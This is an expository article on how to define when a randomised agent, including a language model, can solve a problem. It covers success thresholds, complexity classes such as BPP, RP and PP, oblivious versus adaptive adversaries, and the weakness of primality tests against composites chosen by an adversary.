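# When a randomised agent counts as able to solve a problem: success thresholds, task distributions and adversarial instances

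## What a claim that a randomised agent can solve a problem must specify

A randomised agent is a program or other system whose behaviour depends partly on chance. The usual quick tests of whether a large number is prime, for example, do arithmetic with other numbers picked at random, and language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. Such an agent may solve a problem on one run and fail on the same problem on another. "It can solve this" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies how often the agent must succeed, on which problems, and who picks them. Theorists of computation and people who test AI systems have both developed conventions for specifying these things, and an agent can pass under one convention and fail under another.

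Philosophers disagree about how often an agent must succeed to have an ability. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) uses "possibilism" for the view that an agent can do something if she does it in at least one relevant possible situation. Jaster rejects this view and argues that the agent must succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A darts player who would hit the bull's eye one time in a thousand therefore does not, for most purposes, have the ability to hit it. The relevant situations and the required proportion both vary with context.

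Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token uniformly at random. It has some probability of producing any text, including a correct proof of Fermat's last theorem. If one possible success were enough for ability, as possibilism holds, UNIFORM could do whatever any language model can do. A claim of ability therefore needs a success threshold, though not always a high one. Harding and Sharadin point out that a single situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern.

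### The success probability of one instance

Take one instance x, meaning one particular problem: this number to test, that task to complete. Let r stand for all the random choices in a run. The textbook chapter *Modeling randomized computation* contains a convenient way to write this down, in which the agent becomes an ordinary deterministic procedure A(x; r) with the coin tosses r as a second input. A success test then settles whether the output solves x. The success probability is

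ρ(x) = Pr over r [ A(x; r) passes the success test for x ],

where x stays the same and only r varies. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the same quantity for language-model agents, as the mean of a grade of 0 or 1 over the runs that a given setup could produce on task x. Their r includes any randomness in the environment or in the user's side of a conversation. For a fixed task ρ(x) is a fixed number, and usually nobody knows it. Repeated runs randomise the outcome and leave the number alone.

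Testers therefore estimate ρ(x) by the fraction of runs that succeed. (Jaster makes a corresponding distinction for people, between an agent's track record and her success rate across possible situations.) The estimate is weakest where successes are rare. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as out of a model's reach if the success probability is below about 0.023, because after 128 runs without a success, the 95% confidence interval still includes true rates up to roughly 3/128. A model with a success probability of exactly 0.023 would fail 128 times in a row about one time in twenty, but would succeed 23 times on average over a thousand runs.

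A value of ρ(x) applies only to a particular setup, which must include a budget. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) compares two versions of a model that succeed with probabilities 1/10 and 2/5 per attempt, where each attempt takes c units of work. To reach 90% reliability by repeated independent attempts, the weaker version needs a budget of 22c and the stronger one 5c. Only the stronger version can therefore solve the task at that standard with a budget of 10c, but both can with 22c. Sunehag also grades only the system's final answer, so a run counts as a failure if the surrounding software generates a correct draft and discards it.

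Harding and Sharadin distinguish competence from performance, since a model may have an ability and still fail under a clumsy prompt. A low ρ(x) under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of inability. A tester might prefer to claim only that *some* prompt makes ρ(x) high, but the tester could then choose a prompt that supplies the answer. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a user tells a model to reply 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model may answer correctly every time, so that ρ(x) = 1, without doing any addition. The same instruction makes it fail on 12 + 30. A claim that a model can add must therefore cover a range of sums, all prompted in the same way.

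### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the claim covers a range of instances, such as all sums of two two-digit numbers, and perhaps comes with a task distribution D that gives the probability of meeting each one. With a success threshold of two-thirds, "the agent can solve these problems" has at least four readings.

| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | ρ(x) ≥ 2/3 for every x in the range | On any instance whatever, a run succeeds with probability at least two-thirds |
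| Average success | E[ρ(x)] ≥ 2/3, with x drawn from D | Draw an instance, run the agent once: the probability of success is at least two-thirds |
| Two-level guarantee | Pr[ρ(x) ≥ 2/3] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from D | On all but a share δ of instances, a run succeeds with probability at least two-thirds |
| At least one success in k runs | 1 − (1 − ρ(x))ᵏ ≥ 2/3 for a given x | Run the agent k times on the instance: the probability that some run succeeds is at least two-thirds |

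A worst-case guarantee requires that, for every instance x in the range, at least two-thirds of the possible random strings r lead to success. The instance is fixed before r is drawn, so the only randomness is the agent's. *Modeling randomized computation* gives a definition of this form for yes-or-no problems, and the chapter's commentary states explicitly that the probability is over the coin tosses, never over the choice of input.

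Average success draws x and r together, so their order no longer matters. An agent can average two-thirds by succeeding two times in three on every instance, or by always solving two-thirds of the instances and never solving the rest. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks, drawn with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, on which an agent succeeds with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not the agent's success rate on either task. Swapping the two weights raises the average to 0.65, although the agent is the same.

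A two-level guarantee separates two sources of failure by requiring that, for most instances x, the agent succeeds for most of its random choices r. The allowance of one-third covers failures due to unlucky random choices, which repeated runs may correct. The share δ covers instances on which the agent may fail however many times it runs.

Requiring success at least once in k runs is much weaker than requiring success for most r, because only one of the k sampled values of r has to succeed. Testers of language models call the probability of at least one success pass@k. An agent with ρ(x) = 0.1 reaches the two-thirds threshold at k = 11, and UNIFORM also reaches it on any problem with a written answer, for some extremely large k. The value of such a claim depends on having a checker, a procedure that can tell whether a proposed answer is acceptable. Without one, the user of the eleven-run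 agent has eleven answers, of which perhaps one is right, and cannot tell which.

### Two agents with the same average

A small example shows how much the readings can differ. Four problems are equally likely to come up. Agent A always solves two of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each of the four half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ρ on the four problems | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
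| Average success | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Problems solved at the two-thirds threshold | 2 | 0 |
| Problems solved at a threshold of one-half | 2 | 4 |
| Success probability on the worst problem | 0 | 0.5 |
| At least one success in two runs, averaged over problems | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Two successes in two runs, averaged over problems | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A looks better at the two-thirds threshold, where it solves two problems and B solves none. At a threshold of one-half, B solves all four. B also has the better worst case. The agents are the same in every row of the table, and only the criterion used to judge them changes.

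Whether A or B is preferable depends on the use. A person who can check answers and try again should prefer B, because after ten runs its chance of at least one success on any given problem of the four is above 99.9%, while A will never solve the two it fails on. A person who gets one attempt, cannot check the answer and knows which problems suit A should give those problems to A. A success rate of one-half is impressive if the four problems are long proofs, but if they are yes-or-no questions, B may only be guessing at random, and more runs will not help.

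### Who chooses the instance, and what that person can foresee

An adversary knows how the agent works and looks for an instance on which it will fail, whereas a benchmark author draws problems from D without trying to make the agent fail. The adversary can make A fail every time by picking one of the two problems it cannot solve. Against B, the adversary cannot push the success probability below one-half, even after reading all of its code, as long as B tosses its coins after the problem is chosen. Coins tossed at that point are fresh randomness. A worst-case guarantee on ρ(x) holds against an adversary who must choose before the coins are tossed, because ρ(x) is a probability over r for a fixed x.

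The problem changes when the adversary can see the results of the agent's coin flips. This distinction comes from the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) call an adversary oblivious if it knows the algorithm's description but must write out the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm makes any move. An adaptive adversary picks each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers.

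*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives the example of a computer with two pages of memory and a fast cache that holds one of them. When someone requests the page missing from the cache, the program fetches it and then evicts one of the two pages at random, with equal probability. An oblivious adversary has to guess which page is in the cache, so he forces a miss in every one of n rounds with probability only 1/2ⁿ. An adaptive adversary sees which page stayed, requests the other, and forces a miss every round. He needs to see only the program's past random choices, because those already determine whether his next request will miss. A search tree that uses random priorities to stay balanced can fail in a similar way. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains that an adversary who sees the priorities can delete and reinsert each element until it gets a suitably low one,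 which turns the tree into a long list.

In the cache problem, what a randomised algorithm can guarantee depends heavily on the adversary. Algorithms are usually judged by the ratio of their cache misses to the fewest possible if the whole request sequence were known in advance. Ben-David and colleagues report that, for a cache of K pages, a randomised algorithm can hold this ratio to the order of log K against an oblivious adversary, whereas no deterministic algorithm can do better than K. They also prove that randomness gives no advantage against an adaptive adversary who can wait until the end to serve his own requests and then do so with the fewest misses. Some deterministic algorithm can match any ratio that a randomised one guarantees against this adversary.

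Seeing earlier runs helps an adversary less if the agent starts every run from scratch and draws new coins each time. An adversary who can predict the coming r is more dangerous, because he can choose x to suit it. The agent's probability of success against him is the probability of drawing an r that works for every x. The values of ρ(x) do not determine this probability. Suppose that B tosses one coin, solves problems 1 and 2 on heads, and solves problems 3 and 4 on tails. Each problem has ρ(x) = 0.5, but an adversary who knows the toss can always choose a problem that B will fail, so B's success probability falls to zero. If B instead solves all four problems on heads and none on tails, each ρ(x) is still 0.5, but knowing the toss does not help the adversary, and B still succeeds half the time.

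A fixed random seed makes an agent's output trivial to predict. Software normally generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and Sunehag notes that the seed, the model's state, its inputs and the exact numerical operations together determine a language model's whole output. Decoding without sampling, in which the model takes the highest-scoring token at every step, removes the random draw. In both cases, unless the environment adds randomness, ρ(x) can only be 0 or 1 for the agent as it actually runs. If B's coin always lands heads, B has success probabilities 1, 1, 0 and 0 and becomes agent A. Anyone with a copy of such an agent can search for an instance it fails on, and it will fail on that instance in every later run. Ben-David and colleagues call the answers of a deterministic algorithm "completely predictable", and for such algorithms there is no difference between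 oblivious and adaptive adversaries. Keeping the seed secret helps only until the adversary has seen enough outputs to know which instances the agent fails on.

A fixed r does no harm if it works for every x. Such an r exists when errors are rare enough, but knowing that most r work for each x does not in general guarantee one. B's coin is a counterexample, since heads fails on two problems and tails on the other two. *Modeling randomized computation* gives the argument for yes-or-no problems whose inputs are strings of n bits. There are 2ⁿ such inputs. If the agent errs on each with probability at most 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that a random r errs on any of them is at most 2ⁿ × 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ = 0.1. At least nine in ten choices of r are therefore right on every input of that length, so an adversary who knows that the agent uses one of them can't find an input of that length on which it fails.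 An error rate of one-third is far too high for this argument, but running the agent many times with fresh coins and taking the majority answer reduces it.

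## Yes-or-no problems and the two-thirds threshold

A majority vote is simplest to analyse when there are only two possible answers, because all the mistaken runs then give the same wrong one. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory that computers need to solve them, work mostly with such yes-or-no problems. Is this number prime? Does any choice of true and false for its variables make this logical formula true? Their standard class of problems for randomised agents is BPP, which stands for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. A yes-or-no problem belongs to BPP if some randomised algorithm meets two conditions:

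- On an input of n bits, it halts within some fixed polynomial number of steps, such as 5n³, however its coins fall.
- On every input x, it gives the right answer with probability ρ(x) of at least 2/3.

The algorithm must output yes with probability at least 2/3 on every yes-instance and at most 1/3 on every no-instance, so this probability can never lie strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

The second condition is a worst-case guarantee, so the probability is over the coins alone. Only 1,000 of the whole numbers from 1 to a million are perfect squares, so a program that tests for squares by always answering no is right on 99.9% of those numbers. It still fails the BPP condition, because ρ(x) = 0 on every square. The problem itself is in BPP because other programs meet its requirements. Membership is a property of the problem, and one such program is enough to establish it.

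In *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines*, Gill (1977) defined several classes of problems that randomised machines can solve in polynomial time. He compared them with NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. According to the NYU lecture notes *Stochastic Choices*, some surprising randomised tests for primality had prompted his work. Gill defined a machine's output on a given input as the one that occurs with probability greater than 1/2. This threshold is lower than two-thirds, and the difference matters when someone runs the machine repeatedly.

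### How voting reduces the error

Fix an instance x and write p for ρ(x), with p above 1/2. Run the algorithm k times with fresh coins, where k is odd to avoid ties, and take the majority answer. The fraction of wrong runs has mean 1 − p. The majority is wrong only if this fraction reaches 1/2, which means that it exceeds its mean by at least p − 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that can happen. For k independent quantities that each equal 0 or 1, the probability that their average exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²k). Putting t = p − 1/2 gives

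Pr [ majority wrong ] ≤ exp( −2k(p − 1/2)² ).

The University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation*, also lecture notes, works through the case p = 2/3, in which the bound becomes exp(−k/18).

The first few votes help only modestly. At p = 2/3, three runs give a correct majority with probability 20/27, or about 74%, and five runs give 79%. To bring the error bound down to 1%, k must be at least ln(100) / (2(p − 1/2)²), or about 2.3 / (p − 1/2)².

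| Success probability of one run | Margin over 1/2 | Runs for 1% error, from the bound | Runs for 1% error, from the binomial distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 15 | 5 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 37 | 19 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 83 | 47 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 23,026 | about 13,500 |

The last column comes from the probabilities of each possible number of wrong runs. At p = 2/3, a majority of 47 runs is wrong if 24 or more of them are, and the probability of this is

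Σ C(47, j) (1/3)ʲ (2/3)⁴⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = 24 to 47,

which comes to 0.90%. With 45 runs the error is still 1.03%, so 47 is the smallest odd number that will do. (The figure for 0.51 uses the normal approximation to the binomial.) Hoeffding's bound is therefore too pessimistic by a factor of nearly two at p = 2/3, but it shows how the cost grows. Halving the margin multiplies the number of runs by four. Reducing the error is much cheaper: at p = 2/3, the bound gives 166 runs for an error of one in ten thousand and 249 for one in a million.

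### Why two-thirds is a convention

BPP is the same class whether its threshold is 0.51 or 0.99. Any problem that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Conversely, if an algorithm is right with probability 0.51 on every input, running it 23,026 times and taking the majority answer raises that probability to 0.99. The number of runs doesn't depend on the input's length, so a polynomial running time stays polynomial. Hempel (2006), in *Randomized Algorithms and Complexity Theory*, uses 3/4, while St. Francis Xavier University's *Probabilistic Computation* (2026) allows any constant margin over one-half and calls the usual value of 2/3 arbitrary.

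The margin above 1/2 can shrink as inputs grow. *Modeling randomized computation* proves that the class stays the same if the success probability is only 1/2 + 1/q(n), where q is a polynomial. With a margin of 1/n, reducing the error to 1% takes about 2.3n² runs, which is still polynomial but comes to 2.3 million for an input of 1,000 bits. The threshold can also rise towards 1 as inputs grow. By the University of Waterloo argument, a majority vote over 18n runs with p = 2/3 brings the error below e⁻ⁿ.

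This freedom does not extend to thresholds of exactly 1/2 or exactly 1. A program that ignores its input and tosses a fair coin is right with probability 1/2 on every instance of every yes-or-no problem, so a threshold of 1/2 would count every such problem as solvable, including those that no computer can solve. At a threshold of 1, no sequence of coin tosses may lead to an error, so the algorithm could act as if every toss had come up tails, without using randomness. The class would then be P, the problems that deterministic algorithms solve in polynomial time. Voting never reduces the error to exactly zero, so it cannot show that P and BPP are equal. Hempel reports the conjecture that they are, but nobody has proved it.

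The threshold is a convention when we classify problems, but it matters for a particular agent on a budget. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.51 on every instance and its user can afford eleven runs, a majority vote over those runs is correct only about 53% of the time. Under the theorem, the original agent and the agent with 23,026 runs count as equally good evidence that the problem is feasible, but they are not equivalent for someone who has to pay for the runs.

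### When the margin can be exponentially small

The class PP (probabilistic polynomial time) keeps the threshold at one-half but drops the required margin. The algorithm must say yes with probability above 1/2 on yes-instances and below 1/2 on no-instances, by any amount. An algorithm that tosses m coins has 2ᵐ equally likely runs, and just over half of them need to give the correct answer. The St. Francis Xavier University notes describe a machine that says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ on yes-instances of length n and 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ on no-instances. By Hoeffding's bound, about 2.3 × 4ⁿ runs are enough to reduce its error to 1%, which is 2.5 trillion runs for a 20-bit input and roughly 3 × 10³⁰ for a 50-bit input.

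Hempel's proof that PP contains all of NP shows how little a PP algorithm has to do. Given a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, the algorithm must decide whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. It picks an assignment at random and says yes if the formula comes out true. Otherwise, it tosses a fair coin to choose its answer. If no assignment works, it says yes with probability exactly 1/2, which Hempel's definition of PP counts as a no. If exactly one assignment works, the probability is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Biasing the coin very slightly towards no would bring the first probability below 1/2 while keeping the second above it.

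With 30 variables, this algorithm "solves" the problem in the sense of PP while behaving almost exactly like a coin toss. Getting a reliable answer by voting would take more than 10¹⁹ runs, whereas trying every assignment, the crudest deterministic search, takes about a billion steps. Hempel calls PP algorithms "useless in practice", although theorists learn a good deal from the class.

PP has this weakness because, unlike BPP, it doesn't require a fixed gap between the probability of answering yes on yes-instances and on no-instances. The choice of one-half as the cut-off isn't the cause. As the St. Francis Xavier University notes point out, any other cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 would define PP equally well. An agent that says yes with probability 0.8 + 1/2ⁿ on yes-instances and 0.8 − 1/2ⁿ on no-instances has the same weakness, since its user still has to tell two nearly equal probabilities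 apart.

### When errors fall on one side

Some algorithms make mistakes in only one direction. The class RP, for randomised polynomial time, contains the problems for which a fast algorithm never outputs yes on a no-instance and outputs yes on every yes-instance with probability at least 1/2. (Hempel credits Adleman and Manders with introducing it in 1977.) Because a single yes is conclusive, the right way to combine runs is to answer yes if any run outputs yes, rather than to take a vote. If each run on a yes-instance outputs yes with probability p, the probability of error after k independent runs is (1 − p)ᵏ.

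Seven runs bring the error below 1% at p = 1/2, and five do at p = 2/3. The rule also works when p is far below one-half, taking 44 runs at p = 0.1 and 459 at p = 0.01. Under a majority vote, an agent that says yes to a yes-instance one time in a hundred would almost always answer no. The number of runs needed for an error of 1% grows roughly as 4.6/p, with no squared term, so improving a weak agent takes far fewer runs than it does under voting.

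Any constant above zero therefore defines the same class, and Hempel proves that a success probability of 1/q(n) on yes-instances is enough, for any polynomial q. Hempel also shows that every RP problem is in BPP. If we run the algorithm twice and say yes if either run does, the success probability on yes-instances rises from above 1/2 to above 3/4, and there are still no errors on no-instances.

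An exponentially small success probability causes the same difficulty here as in PP. If the algorithm for logical formulas answers no whenever its random assignment fails, instead of tossing a coin, it never wrongly answers yes. But it may find a lone satisfying assignment only once in 2ⁿ runs. Hempel defines NP as the class of problems for which some fast randomised algorithm has a nonzero probability of answering yes on every yes-instance and never answers yes on a no-instance. Such an algorithm can solve the problem only in the possibilist's sense.

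An agent can also avoid wrong answers altogether if it may decline to answer. Suppose one RP algorithm is conclusive when it says yes, and a second, for the reversed question, is conclusive when it says no to the original one. An agent that runs both and reports "undecided" if neither gives its conclusive answer is never wrong. It is undecided with probability below 1/2, so ten repetitions leave the user without an answer less than one time in a thousand. Problems with such algorithms form the class ZPP, for zero-error probabilistic polynomial time.

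### When voting makes an agent worse

Majority voting helps only if p is above 1/2 on the instance at hand. At exactly 1/2 it changes nothing, and below 1/2 it makes the agent less likely to be right. For example, an agent that is right one time in three on some instance has only a 0.9% chance of being right after a majority vote over 47 runs, because most of the runs will probably be wrong.

Majority voting can lower an agent's average success even when that average starts above one-half. Suppose an agent is right with probability 0.9 on half of the instances and 1/3 on the other half. Its average success is about 62%. After a majority vote over 47 runs, it is almost certain to be right on the first half and almost certain to be wrong on the second, so its average falls to about 50%. The worst-case condition in BPP rules out such agents, which is why amplification works for BPP whichever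 instance comes up.

The runs must also be independent once the instance is fixed. Suppose that an agent draws a random table at start-up and uses it in every later run, and that one-third of the possible tables make it answer x incorrectly. Then ρ(x) = 2/3. But the runs after a given start-up all agree, so the majority is wrong with probability 1/3 however many runs there are. Restarting the agent before each run would make the runs independent, and the figure of 47 would apply again.

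A third assumption is that the problem has a single correct answer, so that all successful runs agree. This is always true of yes-or-no problems. When a problem has many acceptable answers, the successful runs may all give different ones, and there may be no majority answer.

The margin on every instance is usually the hardest of these conditions to establish. Mathematicians have proved it for particular algorithms, such as the standard primality tests, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary randomised program has a margin on every input. Testing a random sample of inputs cannot establish this either, because the inputs without a margin may be rare.

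### Promise problems

Sometimes the margin is missing because of the problem itself. Bun (2023), in *Finish BPP ⊆ PH, Promise Problems, Randomized Reductions*, gives an example in which each instance contains a randomised program M, an input w for M, and a time limit. The question is whether M accepts w (answers yes) within the limit with probability at least 2/3. The obvious algorithm runs M once and returns its answer. This works if M accepts with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. But if the probability is 1/2, the right answer is no, and the algorithm gives it only half the time. More runs and a higher cut-off would handle that case, but M's probability might instead be 2/3 − 1/2ⁿ, where n is the length of w. Telling this apart from 2/3 by sampling takes on the order of 4ⁿ runs. Nobody knows whether the problem is in BPP.

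We can fix this by excluding the programs in the gap. A promise problem divides inputs into yes-instances, no-instances and inputs that do not count. A solver must be right on the first two sets and may do anything on the third. Theorists extend BPP to promise problems by requiring a success probability of 2/3 on every yes-instance and every no-instance. In Bun's example, the promise is that the probability that M outputs yes lies outside the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. Under that promise, running M once and returning its answer meets the 2/3 requirement.

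Bun's notes include a related problem about circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. The problem is to decide, given a circuit and a number p, whether the circuit outputs 1 on at least a share p + 1/10 of its possible inputs or on at most p − 1/10. An algorithm can try random inputs and compare the observed share of 1s with p. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 random inputs are enough for an error of 1%, even if the circuit has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Without the promise that one of the two cases holds, two circuits could differ on a single input and have different correct answers, and a sample of this size would almost never tell them apart.

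The idea came from cryptography. In *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984) wanted to define precisely what it means to break a code. A codebreaker needs a method that recovers the message when the key and the coded text are genuine, and the method's output on any other input does not matter. In an ordinary yes-or-no problem, the method would also have to recognise inputs that are not genuine, which may be hard even when breaking the code is easy. A designer who relied on the difficulty of this larger problem could end up with a code that is easy to break.

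Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, argues that almost everyone who thinks about computational problems uses promises without noticing. A textbook problem may begin "given a planar graph" (a network that one can draw on paper without crossing lines). A program can quickly check that its input is such a graph, so leaving the promise unstated does no harm. But if the problem begins "given a Hamiltonian graph" (a network with a round trip that visits every point exactly once), the check may be harder than the question that follows it. Treating every other graph as a no-instance would then drastically change the problem's difficulty.

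A promise should describe the instances, and a tester has to state it without looking at where a particular agent fails. Otherwise the tester could exclude every instance on which the agent lacks a margin, and any agent would pass. Even when the promise is properly stated, the user can't rely on the solver to warn them that an input breaks it. Goldreich requires a larger program that uses such a solver to be correct whatever the solver outputs on inputs outside the promise.

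Even and colleagues give a program that meets this requirement. It decides whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, using a solver that can tell which of two formulas is satisfiable, on the promise that exactly one of them is. For each variable in turn, the program gives the solver two versions of the formula, one with the variable set to false and one with it set to true, and keeps the version the solver picks. The promise fails if both versions are satisfiable or neither is, but then the choice does not matter, because either both versions can still lead to a satisfying assignment or no assignment can work. After the last variable, the program checks whether the formula is true, so a meaningless answer from the solver can never lead it to a wrong yes.

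## Primality tests on random numbers and on chosen numbers

Encryption software often has to test whether a number is prime. Usually it needs a new prime, so it draws large odd numbers at random and tests each until one passes. Sometimes another party sends a number and claims that it is prime, and the software has to check. The same randomised test can be used in both cases, but the other party may have chosen a number that fools the test. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, measured how often such numbers pass.

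### The Fermat test and the numbers that defeat it

Fermat's little theorem states that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. This gives a simple test for a number n:

1. Pick a whole number a, called the base, at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Find the remainder of aⁿ⁻¹ on division by n. Repeated squaring makes this fast even if n has hundreds of digits.
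3. If the remainder is not 1, answer "composite", meaning not prime. If it is 1, answer "probably prime".

A prime always passes the test, so the answer "composite" is always right, and the only possible error is to pass a composite number. For example, 15 fails with base 2, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, but it passes with four of the 14 possible bases (1, 4, 11 and 14).

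For most composites n, at least half of the bases expose n. Suppose some base b exposes n and shares no factor with it. If another base a lets n pass, then the product ab exposes n, because (ab)ⁿ⁻¹ = aⁿ⁻¹ × bⁿ⁻¹ leaves the same remainder as bⁿ⁻¹. Different values of a give different products, so at least as many bases expose n as let it pass. The success probability ρ(n) is therefore at least one-half, and repeated runs quickly reduce the error.

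Carmichael numbers are the composites for which no such b exists. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a has no factor in common with 561, then by Fermat's theorem a² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore when divided by 561. Of the 560 possible bases, 2 × 10 × 16 = 320 have no factor in common with 561, and none of these shows that it is composite. The other 240 share a factor with 561 and do show it, so ρ(561) is about 43%.

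Repeating the test still works for 561, where nine random bases bring the error below 1%. It works less well for the Carmichael number 294,409 = 37 × 73 × 109. Of the 294,408 bases, 279,936 (95%) fail to expose it as composite, so bringing the error below 1% takes 92 runs. A base exposes a Carmichael number only if it is a multiple of one of the number's prime factors. If there are three prime factors and all exceed a million, fewer than three bases in a million expose the number. If each prime factor has a hundred digits, the chance that a random base exposes the number is practically zero, and no feasible number of runs will help.

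Only 43 Carmichael numbers lie below a million, so they hardly affect the Fermat test's average success on random numbers. But they rule out a worst-case guarantee, and anyone who wants the test to fail can choose one as the input.

### The Miller–Rabin test

The Miller–Rabin test also checks how the powers of a reach 1. If p is prime and x² leaves remainder 1 on division by p, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so p divides one of the factors. The remainder of x is therefore either 1 or p − 1, also written −1. If x² leaves remainder 1 on division by n but x leaves neither 1 nor n − 1, then n is composite.

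To use this fact, the test writes n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d, where d is odd. It computes the remainder of aᵈ, then squares repeatedly to get the remainders of a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on. The number n passes if aᵈ leaves remainder 1, or if −1 appears somewhere in the sequence before aⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise the test outputs "composite".

For 561, we have 560 = 2⁴ × 35. Base 2 gives the remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1 for the powers 35, 70, 140 and 280. The power 560 therefore also leaves remainder 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test with this base. But the remainder just before 1 is 67, which is neither 1 nor −1, and this proves that 561 is composite. Only 10 of the 560 bases, including 50, fail to show that 561 is composite, so a single run now succeeds with probability above 98%.

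As Albrecht and colleagues explain, results by Monier and Rabin imply that an odd composite n passes the test for at most a quarter of the bases from 1 to n − 1. This bound holds however n was chosen, so the probability that t rounds with fresh random bases all miss a composite is at most 4⁻ᵗ. A common target in cryptography is an error probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, which the bound guarantees after 40 rounds.

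### Why random numbers need fewer rounds

A program that chooses its own numbers at random needs far fewer than forty rounds. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, analysed a procedure that draws k-bit odd numbers uniformly at random, tests each with t rounds of Miller–Rabin and outputs the first one that passes them all. They derived upper bounds on the probability that this output is composite.

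| Size of number | Rounds | Limit on the probability that a given composite passes | Limit on the probability that the procedure outputs a composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10 | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁴ |
| 300 bits | 5 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| 600 bits | 1 | 2⁻² | 2⁻⁷⁵ |

They also give a general limit for a single round on k-bit numbers, k² × 4^(2−√k). This is 1 for 64-bit numbers, which is no help, but 2⁻⁴⁰ for 1,024-bit numbers.

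These limits are remarkable because only about one in 208 odd numbers of 600 bits is prime. If every composite passed one round with probability one-quarter, about 52 composites would pass for each prime that did, and the procedure's output would be composite about 98% of the time. The quarter bound alone therefore doesn't show that the output is probably prime. A separate proof, completed in *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test*, showed that the procedure's error is at most 4⁻ᵗ for numbers of every size.

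The procedure does so well because most composites have almost no bases that let them pass, though the number can vary widely. Only 2 of the 10,402 bases for 10,403 (101 × 103) let it pass, namely 1 and 10,402. For 12,403 (79 × 157), 3,042 of the 12,402 bases do, or nearly a quarter. The count depends on how much the prime factors have in common after we subtract 1 from each. This gives 100 and 102 for 10,403, whose largest common factor is 2, and 78 and 156 for 12,403, whose largest common factor is 78.

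The prime factors of a large random composite are rarely so closely related. Damgård and colleagues describe the composites that pass the test for unusually many bases, and show that they are rare. They bound the average error over all the numbers the procedure might draw, so numbers like 12,403 contribute very little.

### Why the average-case figure does not apply to a supplied number

The error bounds of Damgård and colleagues depend as much on n being drawn at random as on the test. If another party chooses n, they can pick a composite that passes each round with probability close to 1/4. Such composites are rare, but that offers no protection once the other party has found one. Making n larger doesn't help, although it greatly reduces the error for random numbers.

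OpenSSL, which Albrecht and colleagues describe as the most widely used open-source cryptographic library, based its default number of rounds on these average-case results. The version they studied ran 27 rounds on numbers below 150 bits, 3 on numbers of 850 to 1,299 bits, and 2 on anything larger. These defaults are sensible for random numbers, because larger random numbers need fewer rounds. But for a 2,048-bit number supplied by someone else, two rounds guarantee only that the error probability is at most 1/16, whereas the documented figure was below 2⁻⁸⁰. BoringSSL, a library derived from OpenSSL, has a code comment explaining that the table of rounds is for random input. Albrecht and colleagues found no warning in OpenSSL's documentation for users who test numbers from other sources.

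Even the worst-case figure is easy to misread. It limits the probability that a composite number passes the test, not the probability that a number that has passed is composite. If a supplier sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the test runs. Java's documentation, as quoted by Albrecht and colleagues, stated that a number that passes is prime with at least a given probability, but no test can guarantee this without information about where the number came from.

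### What happened to chosen composites in 2018

Someone might pass off a composite as prime to spy on other people's messages. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret key over an open line by calculating with public numbers that are supposed to be prime. If one of these numbers is a suitable composite, an eavesdropper can break the problem of finding the key into much smaller problems. Software often gets these numbers from a server or copies them from a standard. In 2016 the developers of socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals, announced that the 1,024-bit "prime" written into their program was not prime. They could not rule out that someone had planted it.

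Albrecht and colleagues examined 14 libraries and tried to produce composites that each would accept as prime. In the table, t is the number of rounds the caller requests.

| Library | Documented error | How often a chosen composite passed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1 time in 16, at 2,048 bits | Too few rounds by default |
| Libgcrypt 1.8.2 | none given | 1 time in 1,024 | Only 5 rounds if the caller bypasses the usual function |
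| GMP 6.1.2 | 4⁻ᵗ | always, for t up to 15 | Predictable bases |
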